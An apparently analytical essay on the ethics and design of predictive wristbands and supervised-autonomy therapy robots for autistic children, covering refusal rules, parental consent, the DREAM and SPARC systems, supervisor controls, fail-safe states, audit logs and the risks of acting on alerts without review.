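Bell, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons on Collecting Data from Autistic Children using Wrist-worn Sensors*, show that children can refuse for very different reasons. They tried three designs of wristband with 16 autistic and 12 neurotypical pupils. The autistic pupils rejected the bands outright 14 times, while the neurotypical pupils never did. One small boy, who chewed most things, kept pulling his off with his teeth. Another child wore the band contentedly for 20 minutes, then removed it when other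 children came in.

A secondary pupil asked many questions about how the sensor worked and then refused it, saying that he "wasn't a criminal" and didn't want to be "tracked". By the last session he was willing to hold it in his hand. Bell and colleagues call this a breakthrough and suggest that longer desensitisation might help. That seems the wrong conclusion, because exposure can make a strange material familiar, but this boy objected to the device's purpose. He needed an honest account of who would see the data and a free choice about wearing it.

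Bell and colleagues found that children were more likely to leave a sensor alone when a sleeve covered it, and they suggest other discreet places, including inside clothing. Hiding a sensor may be kinder to a child who is sensitive to touch. But a child can't refuse a sensor he doesn't know about, so the adults should show it to him and tell him what it does before they hide it.

### A working rule for refusals

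A child's assent to one session doesn't cover the next. In *Play-Based Naturalistic Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Intervention*, a study of autistic pupils and their classmates, the researchers opened each session with a question such as "Want to come and play?" and looked for signs of assent or dissent. They would have stopped or cancelled any session in which a child dissented, though none did.

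The rule proposed below applies the same idea to Owen and has not been tested. It uses the signs from Taylor and colleagues but is stricter than their procedure, because the band comes off at the first sign and any encouragement comes later.

- Each morning the technician shows Owen the band and asks if he wants it. Unless he says yes or holds out his arm, it stays in the drawer.
- The system stops at once if he says no, removes the band, or pulls, scratches or bites at it. It also stops if he cries, turns away or hides when an adult brings the band or adjusts it. An adult who isn't sure treats the sign as a refusal.
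- If he pushes away the tablet or the break card, the adult stops offering it, whatever the band reports.
- Any adult in the room can stop the system without asking permission. The recording ends along with the alerts, and staff carry on with his ordinary plan.
- The technician may offer the band once more that day, when he is calm, and it restarts only if he agrees. After refusals on three days in a row, nobody offers it until the analyst has looked for the reason and spoken to his parents. Neither she nor they can order it back on.
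- The technician records the time, what Owen did, what was happening and who stopped the system. She writes "refused", never "non-compliant", and nobody makes the refusal a behaviour to reduce.

The limits of one more offer and three days are matters of judgement. The rule will sometimes stop the system just because Owen had an itch, and the clinic will lose an afternoon of data. But continuing when he means to refuse would teach him that saying no to an adult doesn't work, which would undermine his whole plan, because it depends on teaching him that asking works.

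### When he pulls the band off in distress

The rule is hardest to follow when Owen is upset. Suppose he starts to hum over a worksheet, tears off the band and throws it across the room. He may be about to hit someone, and the system has lost its signal in the kind of situation it was built for. This is realistic, since one young child in the study by Bell and colleagues refused the wristband when crying and overwhelmed, but wore it without complaint on calm days.

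After the boy rips the band off his wrist, the rule requires the technician to leave it where it landed. She prompts him to use his break card, moves the other children out of reach if she needs to, and doesn't mention the band again until he has calmed down. She loses little by this, because ripping off the band shows that he is upset more clearly than a phone alert could.

Safety doesn't justify strapping the band back on when Owen refuses it, though staff might argue that it does. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a 2025 article that defends the right to withdraw assent, allows exceptions for an overwhelmingly compelling reason and says that preferences need not come first when safety might be compromised. That can cover stepping between Owen and another child, but the band protects nobody by itself. It only produces a warning, usually a false one, and an adult would have to hold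 his arm to put it on.

They might also say that Owen's agreement that morning should count for more because he was calm. An older teenager could perhaps agree in advance and ask staff to remind him of it when he is upset. An eight-year-old who speaks in short sentences can't bind himself that way, and even the teenager should be able to take the band off.

When the clinic measures accuracy, it should count the episodes missed because the child had taken off the band. If the system catches 80% of episodes while Owen wears the band, but he removes it before a quarter of them, it warns of only 60% overall. A supplier who leaves out the hours without a signal will report the 80%. The clinic should also refuse any strap that a child can't undo, because the lock would protect only the data. By contrast, the fasteners in the study by Bell and colleagues protected the children. The team added them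 to keep the sensors inside the sweatbands after a teacher reported that pupils were taking the sensors out and putting them in their mouths.

### Prediction as surveillance

Other critics make the same objection at greater length as the pupil who said he wasn't a criminal. Autism Answers Back's blog post *Predicting Autistic Behavior or Predicting Compliance?* criticises the 2025 review *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* and calls programs trained on one person "personalized surveillance". The post acknowledges that the review doesn't recommend restraint in response to a prediction, but objects that the review doesn't rule it out and mentions consent only in passing.

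Peer-reviewed work contains similar objections. Gillies-Walker, Ramzan and colleagues (2022), in *You Feel Like You Kind of Walk Between the Two Worlds*, held focus groups with 34 people, including nine autistic adults. One autistic woman said it "freaks me out a bit" that a device would monitor someone and an intervention would follow. She distrusted the idea of an ideal state, which she said people had already used as a weapon against neurologically different people. The researchers add that some autistic people might not want others to detect how they feel.

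In *Perseverations of the Academy*, Williams and Gilbert (2020) surveyed wearables for autism and found that designers concentrated on training social skills. They would prefer devices that help autistic people regulate their own emotions and communicate. In *Counterventions*, Williams, Boyd and colleagues (2023) go further and question the assumption that intervention is urgent, necessary and curative.

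*Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* warns that staff who press a demand until the child gives in may be teaching him to obey adults even when he is uncomfortable. An alert could make this easier. If the technician uses each warning to distract Owen and steer him back to the same worksheet, Owen may hit less often without anyone asking whether the worksheet was too hard. The field's past adds to the distrust. *Listening with Humility*, a 2026 dialogue between behaviour analysts and critical autism scholars, describes early behaviour modification with autistic children as full of harsh aversives (deliberately unpleasant punishments).

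Supporters reply that without a warning someone gets hurt, and that adults taken by surprise are more likely to hold the child down. Care workers in the focus groups wanted to offer reassurance or space earlier, and admitted that they don't always pick the right moment. One mother said her daughter hides her anxiety so well that the family sees nothing until she explodes. Some of the autistic adults liked the idea for themselves. One, who already checks his heart rate on his watch, said he often doesn't realise he is panicking until half an hour in.

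But he reads his own pulse and decides what to do about it, while Owen's is sent to somebody else's phone. The benefit that the reply relies on is also still unproven. Injury and restraint are serious enough to justify a careful trial with children who accept the band, but not to justify putting bands on a whole class or keeping years of a child's pulse data on a supplier's server.

The analyst can address part of the objection by choosing what the system predicts. A program trained partly on emotional outbursts, like those in the 2023 inpatient study, will warn adults about crying and shouting as well as hitting. If she limits Owen's alerts to behaviour that can injure someone, the system is less likely to flag his protests as events to prevent. Adults would still monitor him all day, which is a drawback even if every alert is right.

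### What parents need to know before they agree

There is little evidence about what parents think of such systems. The closest study is *Parent Comfort With Artificial Intelligence-Led Behavioral Therapy for Their Child* (2026), a short paper in JAMA Pediatrics. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, the survey covered 572 US parents of children aged 5 to 17 in November 2025. About 24% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI-led therapy for their child. Parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and privacy, and less about cost or waiting times. Parents whose child had received behavioural therapy in the past year tended to be more comfortable.

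The Harvard Gazette mentions no questions about autism or about alerts that go to an adult, so the 24% can't be taken as a judgment of Owen's wristband. In an earlier survey of 1,620 Chicago parents, reported in *Most parents OK with AI in pediatric emergency care, small study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), more than three-quarters were comfortable with computer programs helping to decide on antibiotics, blood tests or X-ray readings for a child with a respiratory illness. Errors were a leading worry in both surveys. Parents may mind a program less when it informs a doctor than when it acts as the therapist, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to establish that.

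Owen's parents should therefore hear the error rates first, as counts per day, because an AUROC would mean nothing to most families. If his silent trial matched the example school day, the analyst would tell them that the phone would buzz about 46 times a day and about 42 of those alerts would be false. She would also tell them how many of his hits came with no warning, and that nobody has yet tested whether live alerts help children like him. The parents need to agree to the silent trial too, because it records their son even though no phone buzzes.

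They should also know who sees the alerts and the recordings. The technician and the analyst do, but a teacher, the supplier's engineers or an insurer might too. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024), a systematic review, calls for a plain account of the purpose, methods and safeguards of such data collection, and for autistic people to keep control of their information. If the supplier wants Owen's data to train its next product, his parents should be able to refuse and still accept the alerts.

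The analyst should then go through the pre-authorised response with them, so that they know what the technician may and may not do after an alert. They can object to any part of it before the system goes live.

Opting out should require only one message to a named person and take effect the same day. The child should keep the same therapy hours and place at the clinic, and the analyst should explain what will happen to the data already collected. If a clinic makes wearing a wearable band a condition of treatment, a parent's signature isn't evidence of free consent, because the family needs the treatment.

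Owen doesn't wear the band if either he or his parents refuse it. His parents can refuse even if he likes it. If he refuses, it stays off however many bruises they have, but they can still ask the analyst for another way to get an earlier warning, such as teaching everyone who works with him to recognise the hum that comes before a hit.

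## Designing the controls through which a clinician supervises the system

Owen's refusals and his analyst's limits take effect only if someone can carry them out through the machine's controls. If the technician has to unlock a phone, open an app and search a menu to stop the tablet, it will have finished acting before she can stop it. Nobody has yet sent alerts from predictive wristbands to staff in a trial, so the wristbands offer no experience with such controls. Therapy robots do offer that experience, and they are the best-tested case of a machine that chooses its own next step with an autistic child while a therapist watches.

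### From a hidden operator to supervised autonomy

In most research on therapy robots, a person controls the robot remotely without the child knowing, an arrangement researchers call Wizard of Oz. The child sees a robot that waves, waits and gives praise at the right moment, while someone at a computer picks each action. No form of supervision is stricter, because the robot does nothing until a person starts it.

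The drawback is that every session needs an extra person to operate the robot. Because the robot keeps no record of how the child did, staff also have to spend time on that afterwards. Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children*, call the method costly and unsustainable. The operator must understand the therapy as well as the controls, which Mazel and Matu (2019), in *DREAM Lite*, regard as an obstacle to wide use in schools and clinics.

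Esteban and colleagues considered full autonomy, which would remove the operator, neither realistic nor desirable. A robot will sometimes choose badly, and in therapy every action has to suit the goal, the moment and the child. Similarly, about 85% of the people they surveyed agreed that using social robots in therapy for autistic children was ethically acceptable, but only 26% accepted robots that replaced therapists in teaching skills. Parents of autistic children and people who treated or taught such children made up 38% of the respondents.

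DREAM, a European project coordinated by the University of Skövde in Sweden, ran from April 2014 to March 2019. It sought a middle way between full autonomy and manual control, and adopted a form of supervised autonomy that let the therapist override any action before it happened.

### How DREAM divided the work

The robot was NAO, a small humanoid that sat across a table from the child. It taught imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means looking where another person is looking. The sessions used the discrete trials of applied behaviour analysis (ABA). In each trial, the robot gave an instruction and then either praised the child or asked the child to try again.

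When the robot waves and asks a four-year-old to do the same, three ordinary cameras and two depth cameras around the table track the child's body, head and gaze, and the toys in front of him. The designers put no sensors on the child because many autistic children dislike new clothing or equipment.

A program then compares his movement with examples that therapists have labelled and gives each possible behaviour a probability, perhaps 0.6 that he waved and 0.3 that he reached for a toy. A second program uses the history of these readings to estimate how engaged and motivated he is and how well he is doing the task. Either program can report that it failed to recognise anything. This option is useful, and Owen's wristband lacks it if it must produce a number every 15 seconds.

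The part that chooses the robot's next action normally follows a script written by clinicians. It can pause the script to try to regain the child's attention if he has looked away for a while. A simpler layer makes the robot blink, turn its head towards sounds and protect itself if it starts to fall. The therapist can rule out behaviours that a particular child finds hard to bear.

The therapist's screen shows the script beside actions she can choose in place of the robot's. It also shows the system's estimates of the child's behaviour, engagement and performance. Four therapists who had used the system for about six months generally found it useful, but they wanted more accurate recognition and a simpler screen. Their ratings of how easy it was to learn ranged from 2 to 5 out of 5. This feedback is weak evidence about the design because it comes from only four people, all of whom worked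 on the project.

The last part monitors the robot. In the 2017 design, the robot would detect when a technical fault or an ethical problem prevented it from acting, switch to neutral behaviour and alert the therapist that it needed help. The designers didn't want it to freeze, because a child might find that strange. By 2019, this part only kept a log and passed on the therapist's corrections. The automatic alarm was still only planned, so the safeguard that matters most when a supervisor is distracted was the least developed.

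*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes the arrangement in the clinic. One therapist sat at the side of the table. Another, the supervisor, sat behind the child, checked how the system was interpreting the child's behaviour and adjusted the robot's responses if necessary.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Exercises, instructions and the robot's moves | Clinicians, in 12 scripts they wrote beforehand |
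| When to move to a harder exercise | A fixed rule: when the child reached top performance at one level |
| When to give the next instruction | The robot, following the script |
| Whether the child's response was correct | The system, unless the supervisor disagreed |
| Praise or "try again" | The robot, unless the supervisor changed it |
| Help after three failed attempts | The therapist at the table |

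The robot had a limited role, in which it never chose what the child should learn or touched him to guide a movement. Most of the errors the supervisor had to catch were misreadings, such as when the robot failed to recognise a wave made with a bent arm and was about to tell the child to try again.

The system was likely to misread children because its sensors had many limits. Esteban and colleagues report that it could lose track of a child's joints when his limbs overlapped and could follow toys only against a plain background. It recognised happiness better than other expressions. In 2017 its speech recognition worked only in English, although the trial took place in Romania. A supervisor who knew these weak points could concentrate on them, so designers have good reason to tell supervisors where a system fails as well as how often.

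### The two trials of December 2025

Daniel David of Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania and his colleagues published two randomised trials of robot-assisted therapy in *Science Robotics* on 24 December 2025. HealthDay (2026) gives the main figures. The first trial had 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years, who received 12 clinic sessions of either robot-assisted or conventional treatment. The second had 63 children with an average age of 5.9 and used a simpler setup suitable for a school or a home, over five sessions.

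In both trials, the children who worked with the robot did as well as those who had standard treatment, on outcomes that included the three skills the robot taught and some symptoms of autism. Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* reports that the children also seemed more engaged with the robot and less likely to lose interest. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) adds that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, and that children in the second trial imitated the robot better than they imitated a person.

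Engagement should be interpreted with care. In DREAM's earlier experiments with an operator-controlled robot, children looked at the robot more than at a human partner, and showed more positive emotion in two of the three tasks. But Esteban and colleagues found that both helpful and unhelpful behaviours seemed more frequent when the robot was present. A robot that excites a child may make him smile more but also create more work for the adult beside him. In the same experiments, the robot was also less effective than a person at teaching imitation, so the newer result on imitation should not be treated as settled.

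The first trial appears to be the one that Billing and colleagues described five years earlier, but the numbers don't match. They reported that 70 children were assigned to a group and 61 continued past the first assessment, 30 with the robot and 31 with a person. Each child was meant to have eight treatment sessions, not 12, with an assessment before and after. Only 41 children completed all the sessions and assessments. Children who leave early receive less treatment, which makes any two treatments look more alike.

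The second trial probably used DREAM Lite, the simplified version that Mazel and Matu describe. DREAM Lite omitted the cameras around the table, which greatly reduced the robot's ability to make decisions, and the therapist ran it from a tablet while she sat with the child. This solved the staffing problem by giving her the operator's job. If the trial did use DREAM Lite, it tested something closer to remote control than to supervised autonomy.

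The study's five sessions may also have included little therapy. Mazel and Matu planned an initial assessment, three half-hour lessons and a final assessment, which would give only 90 minutes of teaching. However, the design may have changed, because they planned to compare the robot with two weeks on a waiting list, while the 2025 accounts describe a comparison with standard treatment.

### What equivalence leaves open about supervision

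An equivalence trial tests whether two treatments differ by too little to matter. The researchers set in advance the largest difference they would accept, called the margin, and can claim equivalence if the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders* confirms that the researchers registered an equivalence design, which is better than treating the lack of a significant difference in an ordinary trial as proof of equality. HealthDay and Byford don't give the margin, and if it was too wide, the researchers could claim equivalence even if children did meaningfully worse with the robot.

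Neither trial included children who received no therapy, as the researchers acknowledge. Two treatments can have equivalent results because both work, or because neither does much and the children in both groups improve as they get older and more used to the tests.

Even a perfect demonstration of equivalence would apply only to the robot and its supervisors together. In the published accounts, no group used the robot without a supervisor or with one who checked less often. Byford says that a human therapist supervised the robot but not how often the therapist stepped in. If supervisors changed one response in five, the children may have done well because of the corrections. If they changed almost none, either the system was very good or the supervisors missed its mistakes. A clinic would need to staff these three cases quite differently, but the children's test scores could be the same in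 all of them.

The staffing in the clinic trial also makes it a poor guide to Owen's sessions. A child working with the robot had one therapist at the table and another behind him, while a child working without it had one therapist as his partner and another at the side. The robot replaced the therapist who acted as partner, but someone had to watch it, so the number of adults stayed the same. David and colleagues nonetheless present their results as relevant to reducing the human workload of therapy. The trial supports the claim that a robot can take over a structured exercise while two therapists attend to one child, but it doesn't show that a technician in her first week could supervise a tablet while looking after other children.

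The risk was also different. A robot that wrongly asks a child to wave again wastes a few seconds and may annoy him. DREAM's supervisors did not have to judge whether a child was about to hit someone, so its success with imitation games does not show whether they could have done so in time.

### Learning from a supervisor who stays silent

A supervisor who corrects the same mistake every day might want the robot to stop making it. DREAM's researchers developed an iterative method for this called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies).

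1. The system looks at the situation and proposes an action.
2. The supervisor sees the proposal and has a short time to choose a different one.
3. If she chooses, the robot does what she chose. If she does nothing, the robot does what it proposed.
4. The system learns from the result, whichever it was, and uses it to make its next proposals.

A program that learns by ordinary trial and error would have to try some bad actions on a child to find out that they are bad. With SPARC, the supervisor can block a bad action before it happens and still teach the program something.

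Esteban and colleagues describe two early experiments. In one, the supervisor had less work when the robot was learning. In the other, SPARC learned faster and more safely than a method in which people only reward or punish what the robot has already done. They do not describe autistic children taking part in either experiment, and they offer the first only as support for the idea that learning could lighten a therapist's work. The clinic trial did not test SPARC's learning, because the researchers kept the robot's responses fixed to make the results easier to interpret.

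SPARC's weakness is in its third step, which treats the supervisor's silence as consent. The system can't detect whether she is silent because she agrees, because she is picking a toy off the floor, or because she has come to trust the machine too much (automation bias).

Suppose a robot carries out every proposal its supervisor doesn't correct and records it as accepted. It makes 100 proposals, 10 of which are wrong, and the mistakes are spread evenly. If the supervisor looks at 80 proposals and corrects every mistake she sees, she corrects 8 and the robot carries out the other 2. It records 92 acceptances, 20 of them for proposals she never looked at. If she is tired and looks at only 50, she corrects 5 mistakes and misses 5, and more than half of the 95 recorded acceptances are for proposals she never looked at.

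The supervisor's corrections fell from 8 to 5 while more of the robot's mistakes reached the child. On a chart, the drop would look as if the robot had improved and the supervisor had less to do. Any study that counts fewer corrections as a benefit therefore has to check separately, perhaps from video, how many corrections the supervisor should have made.

The fix is to record separately whether the supervisor accepts a proposal, changes it or does not respond, and to have the system learn only from the first two. It would learn more slowly, because a proposal would count as accepted only if the supervisor tapped to accept it. In a fast game, that may require too many taps, and the supervisor could instead label a sample of the proposals after the session.

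For a child like Owen, the system should also not change itself between sessions. His analyst's silent trial tested one version of the software, and its results may not hold for a version that has learned from later sessions. Instead, the system can collect the technician's corrections during the week and use them to propose a new version. The analyst can then test that version on recorded sessions and decide whether to use it. The system improves more slowly this way, but a change in how it treats Owen is a change to his plan, which the analyst is responsible for.

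### When the machine speaks to the child directly

A supervisor can intervene in SPARC because it waits briefly between proposing an action and carrying it out. Some devices have no such wait. One is a social aid that Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University built on Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a tiny display. When the child looks at someone's face, software classifies the expression and relays the result to the child. In their randomised trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019, children who used the glasses at home alongside their usual therapy improved more on a measure of socialisation than children who had only their usual therapy.

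The glasses, unlike the predictive wristbands, have helped autistic children in a controlled trial. But nobody checks a label before the child receives it. If his mother frowns over a recipe and the glasses label her as angry, he may believe it, and she may not know why he has gone quiet. Billing and colleagues left facial expressions out of DREAM's public data because the readings were unreliable. DREAM used different software, so this doesn't show how often the glasses are wrong, but a clinic should ask for their error rate.

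The clinician has to supervise such a device mostly through its settings. She can set it to stay silent when its confidence is low, and limit it to the expressions it recognises well. The child has the best control, since he can take the glasses off. A wrong label from the glasses is also less serious than a tablet wrongly removing his work, because the glasses only give him information and he decides what to do with it.

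Language-model agents such as ASDAgent choose a teaching strategy and write the words for it. They are harder to supervise than DREAM because supervisors could get to know all 12 of DREAM's scripts, but nobody can know in advance every sentence an agent might write. ASDAgent's short list of permitted moves gives some control, but its developers tested it only on transcripts, not with a child, so it is unknown how well a technician could catch its bad sentences.

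The technician would at least need to see the program's sentences before the child hears them. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a 12-word sentence takes her three seconds to read, plus time to think about it. That is manageable if she then says the sentence herself. If a loudspeaker says it, the program should wait for her to approve the sentence with a tap, and a child who is used to quick replies may lose interest during the wait. Until someone tests this with children, the technician should say the sentences herself.

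### What Owen's technician should see

The remaining proposals apply these lessons to Owen's wristband and tablet. An analyst could put them to a supplier as design requirements, but nobody has tested them together.

In *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), Shukla, Oliver and Puig outline a robot for people with intellectual disabilities that has much in common with Owen's system. It would use bodily signals, possibly from a wristband, to decide whether to continue an activity, encourage the person or stop, and would then act with a caregiver's agreement. They suggest that the details the robot communicates to the caregiver could depend on its technical abilities. In a clinic, the analyst should instead decide first what the adult needs to know, and then reject any system that can't provide it.

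An alert should start with what to do, because the technician has only seconds. "Look at Owen" is enough for the first line. Below it, the phone should show how likely the alert is to be right. The program's own estimate would mislead her. If the phone displays 83%, she will take this as the chance that Owen will hit someone, but on the example school day only about 7% of the flags above the threshold were correct. The phone could instead display "4 of the last 46 alerts came before a hit", which the clinic can calculate from its own records.

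The reason given for an alert should describe only the signal, such as "Pulse up for three minutes, arm still", which the child's sensor band can measure. "Anxious about maths" is a guess, and it could lead the clinician to look for anxiety before she looks at the child. If the program is too complicated to give a reason, the message should give the readings without an explanation, because an invented explanation would be worse than none.

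The screen also has to show whether the system is still monitoring Owen. When the phone is quiet, he may be fine, or the band may have lost his pulse an hour ago. A small permanent label that reads "monitoring" or "not monitoring" makes the difference clear without another buzz.

### What happens when nobody answers

Owen's system should do nothing when an alert or a proposal gets no answer, which is the opposite of SPARC's default. In the invented session with 100 proposals, a supervisor who looked at 80 would prevent all 10 mistakes, but 18 good actions would never happen. This is a poor trade-off for a robot in the middle of an imitation game, because the lesson would keep stalling to avoid two trivial errors. The trade-off is worthwhile for actions that remove work, clear a room or call for help.

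The analyst can make exceptions for mild actions, such as the break card, and let them go ahead unless an adult stops them. But she should have to switch on each exception by name, for one child, with an end date. A supplier shouldn't be able to ship a system in which every action proceeds by default and leave the clinic to find out which ones it needs to switch off.

### Stopping, and failing safely

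Any adult in the room may stop the system, so stopping should take one step, with no password. A large button on the tablet would work, and so would one on the wall that staff can reach while holding a door or comforting another child. Owen needs his own way to stop it, perhaps a red card or a picture on the screen that means "go away". Restarting can be slower, since he has to agree to it first.

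The stop must also work when the network fails. Esteban and colleagues mention slow reactions by the robot and connection problems between it and the therapist's computer, but doubt that these much affected the children's performance. The problem is more serious for supervision, because a supervisor whose computer has lost contact with the robot can watch but not intervene. The tablet should therefore automatically stop making offers if it can't reach the technician's phone.

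The supplier should have to specify a safe state for each kind of failure, because switching everything off is not always safe. For example, if Owen's band loses its signal halfway through a break, a tablet that shuts down and brings back the worksheet would cut short the break he was promised, when he may be upset.

| Failure | What the system does | What the technician does |
|---|---|---|
| The band comes off or loses his pulse | Stops estimating and shows "not monitoring" | Follows his ordinary plan |
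| The tablet loses contact with her phone | Makes no new offers | Uses the paper break card |
| Any sensor fails during a break | Lets the break run its full two minutes, then waits | Tells him herself that it is over |
| The tablet restarts | Stays off and remembers how many breaks he has had | Decides with him whether to turn it on |
| The readings are outside the range of the silent trial, as in a fever | Sends no alerts and shows why | Suspends it for the day if he is ill |

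The analyst should cause each of these failures on purpose before Owen uses the system, by pulling off a colleague's band or turning off the wireless connection. The exercise takes an afternoon and shows the technicians what each failure looks like.

### Limits on repetition

Esteban and colleagues worry that a robot might persist with a behaviour after a child has refused to cooperate. In the clinic trial, the fixed protocol kept the robot from repeating itself endlessly by giving a child three attempts at each task before the therapist helped him.

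Owen's tablet needs similar limits. It might offer a break at most once per alert and four times an hour, and make no more offers that session if he has pushed the card away twice. When it reaches a limit, it should notify the technician and stop. The software that enforces these limits should be separate from the program that learns or predicts, so that a new version of the program can't loosen them.

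Too much help can do harm even when the child accepts it. In the same workshop proceedings, Wilson and Tickle-Degnen argue that an assistive robot should match its help to what the person can't yet do, since too much help makes the person dependent and too little leaves them lost. They were writing about older adults sorting their medication, but Owen could come to rely on the tablet in the same way. The tablet could wait a few seconds longer each week before offering the card, so he can ask for a break first.

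### A log of who decided what

DREAM recorded more than 3,000 sessions and 306 hours of therapy, yet the public accounts of its trials leave out the figure most useful to a supervisor, the number of times a person overruled the machine. A clinic can avoid this gap if its system keeps the right record from the first day. For each alert or proposed action, the log should contain:

- the time, the estimate, the threshold and the version of the software
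- what the adult's screen displayed, and whether all the sensors were working
- who was supervising, and whether she approved, changed, stopped or did not answer
- how long she took, and what the system then did
- what Owen did, including any refusal

The name should be a person's, not that of a shared account called "staff". When a substitute takes over the phone at lunch, the phone should require her to sign in, because otherwise the log will record her decisions under the morning technician's name. The system should also record changes to the rules and who made them, since an operations manager who raises a threshold affects more of Owen's day than a technician who dismisses one alert.

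Such a log is also a detailed record of the technician's work, and she may start to tap "approve" quickly if she thinks her employer is timing her. The clinic should tell her what the record is for and who can read it, as it does for Owen's parents. It should also give her the option to record "I wasn't sure." Otherwise, when she is unsure, she would have to approve anyway or leave no answer, which would look like neglect.

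## What goes wrong when alerts are acted on without review

The log will contain little if the clinic stops asking for approval, which could happen gradually. The technician is busy, most alerts are false and a two-minute break seems harmless, so the clinic might let the tablet give Owen a break after every alert, or tell staff to act on the phone's message without looking at him first.

No trial has tested live alerts, so nobody has documented harm from acting on them without review. The first five failures described here are risks inferred by reasoning, although research on self-injury and on the wristbands supports parts of them. The documented harm comes from an older technology, the electric shock device. One such device acted on a sensor's signal without anyone checking it, and another harmed people because staff followed an order that nobody had verified.

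### Breaks that teach Owen to get upset

Owen will use his break card only if asking works at least as well as anything else he could do. If every alert brings a two-minute break, he no longer has to ask. When he tenses up over a worksheet, his pulse rises and the tablet hides the page. A child doesn't need to understand this for it to change what he does. With a cap of four breaks an hour, the tablet could give him 24 breaks in a six-hour school day. If he also asked for six with his card, only a fifth of his breaks would come from asking.

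A more accurate detector makes the problem worse, because breaks follow Owen's agitation more consistently and he learns more quickly that getting worked up ends the lesson. On the example school day, the detector with an AUROC of 0.80 flagged 80% of the moments before a hit and 36% of the others, so a flag was about twice as likely when Owen was close to hitting. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 that also flags 80% of the moments before a hit flags only about 7% of the others, which makes a flag nearly 12 times as likely when he is close to hitting. With a poor detector, breaks come almost at random, which wastes lesson time but teaches him little.

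Behaviour analysts reply that rewarding a precursor can be a sound way to prevent injury. If humming is enough to get Owen out of work, he has no reason to go on to hitting. His plan already uses this idea when staff respond to the pushed paper. But under the plan he hands over the card before the break starts, so the break rewards the request as well as the precursor.

His records can decide which account is right. The analyst should compare several weeks of live alerts with the weeks before them.

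| Hits | Precursors | Requests without a prompt | What has probably happened | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | More | Asking has replaced hitting | Continues, and slowly lengthens the wait for a break |
| Fewer | More | No change | Getting upset has replaced hitting | Gives the break only after he hands over the card |
| Fewer | No change | No change | Early breaks prevent hits but teach him nothing | Practises the card with him when he is calm |
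| No change or more | More | Fewer | The breaks are strengthening the whole run-up to a hit | Stops giving breaks after alerts |

She should also count his minutes of schoolwork, because a boy who is nearly always on a break will rarely hit anyone.

Staff should be concerned if alerts increase from week to week at the same threshold, mostly during lessons. If the records are ambiguous, the analyst can run a short test. For one week, Owen gets the same number of breaks as before, but on a timer and with the alerts silenced. If he is calmer and hits no more often, the link between getting upset and getting a break was the problem. If he hits more, the early breaks were preventing some of the hitting. One week could be unusual for other reasons, so she should switch back and forth between the two arrangements at least twice, which researchers call a reversal design.

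For other children, a break is the wrong response. *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent* reports that about 31% of published self-injury cases continue without any social consequence. It also describes a subtype in which people injure themselves about as often during play as when nobody interacts with them, which suggests that social rewards alone won't help. If an alert brings such a child a break or a friendly adult, he will probably keep injuring himself, and the staff may conclude that they responded too late and ask for a lower alert threshold. The remedy is to require a functional assessment, already standard care, before any automatic response. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour*, a 2025 review, describes individualised, function-based plans as the cornerstone of treatment.

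### Alerts that make staff expect violence

An adult who reads that a child is likely to hit her may stand closer, send the other pupils away, speak more sharply or take hold of the child's wrist. Romani and colleagues warn that an alert "could inadvertently lead to more punitive intervention, such as restraint or coercion". They raise this as a danger to study, not something they observed, and want researchers to specify how carers should respond before anyone uses such alerts.

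The danger is greater because the adult's reaction can cause the behaviour the alert predicted. Owen is humming happily when the phone buzzes with an alert. The technician leans over him and moves his pencil out of reach. With a tense adult now in his way, he hits her, and the log records the alert as correct.

Measured accuracy could be misleading, because it can rise when the system makes Owen's day worse. On the example day, the phone buzzed 46 times and 42 of the alerts were false. If the technician's reaction provoked a hit after only two of those 42, Owen would hit six times that day instead of four, and the share of alerts that were correct would rise from 9% to 13%.

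Programs that use staff records of recent episodes can worsen the spiral. A technician who is braced for violence may log a brushed arm as a hit. The program then counts it as a recent hit by Owen and raises its estimate of the risk of violence over the next few minutes. This triggers another alert, which makes the technician more nervous. Nobody has measured this loop, but it follows from how the programs work.

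Supporters of the systems expect alerts to reduce holds, because an adult surprised by a child may be more likely to grab him. Alerts could lead to fewer holds by some staff and more by others in the same clinic, if an experienced technician responds by offering help and a frightened new one responds by taking hold of the child. Any trial of live alerts should count holds as a main result, alongside hits.

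A clinic can check its own records for this problem. The worst sign is a hold or a blocked movement within a few minutes of an alert, when nobody recorded a precursor. Another is a rise in the share of correct alerts after the system goes live, although the software hasn't changed since the silent trial. The analyst should do a same-day review of any hold that followed an alert, and the technician should have to describe what she saw Owen do. If she can describe only the alert, the clinic should silence the alerts until the staff have practised a different response. They can practise in pairs, with one playing Owen working quietly while the other gets an alert on her phone, glances at him and then does nothing.

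### Pain, illness and noise that nobody looks for

An alert predicts a behaviour but doesn't identify its cause. Suppose Owen has an ear infection. His pulse is up, he finds his worksheet harder to bear than usual and he hits more often. The tablet responds to the alerts by giving him more breaks, which help a little because lessons are tiring with an earache. Because the breaks help, staff can believe his distress is being dealt with and fail to check his ear.

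Pain complicates even a careful assessment. *Self-Injury in Autism Spectrum Disorder and Intellectual Disability*, a review of pain and sensory input, explains that escape from a painful situation can reward self-injury in the same way as escape from a task. Physical conditions and altered pain thresholds may also contribute. An analyst could correctly find in March that Owen hits to escape work, but by October Owen could be hitting for another reason, such as pain.

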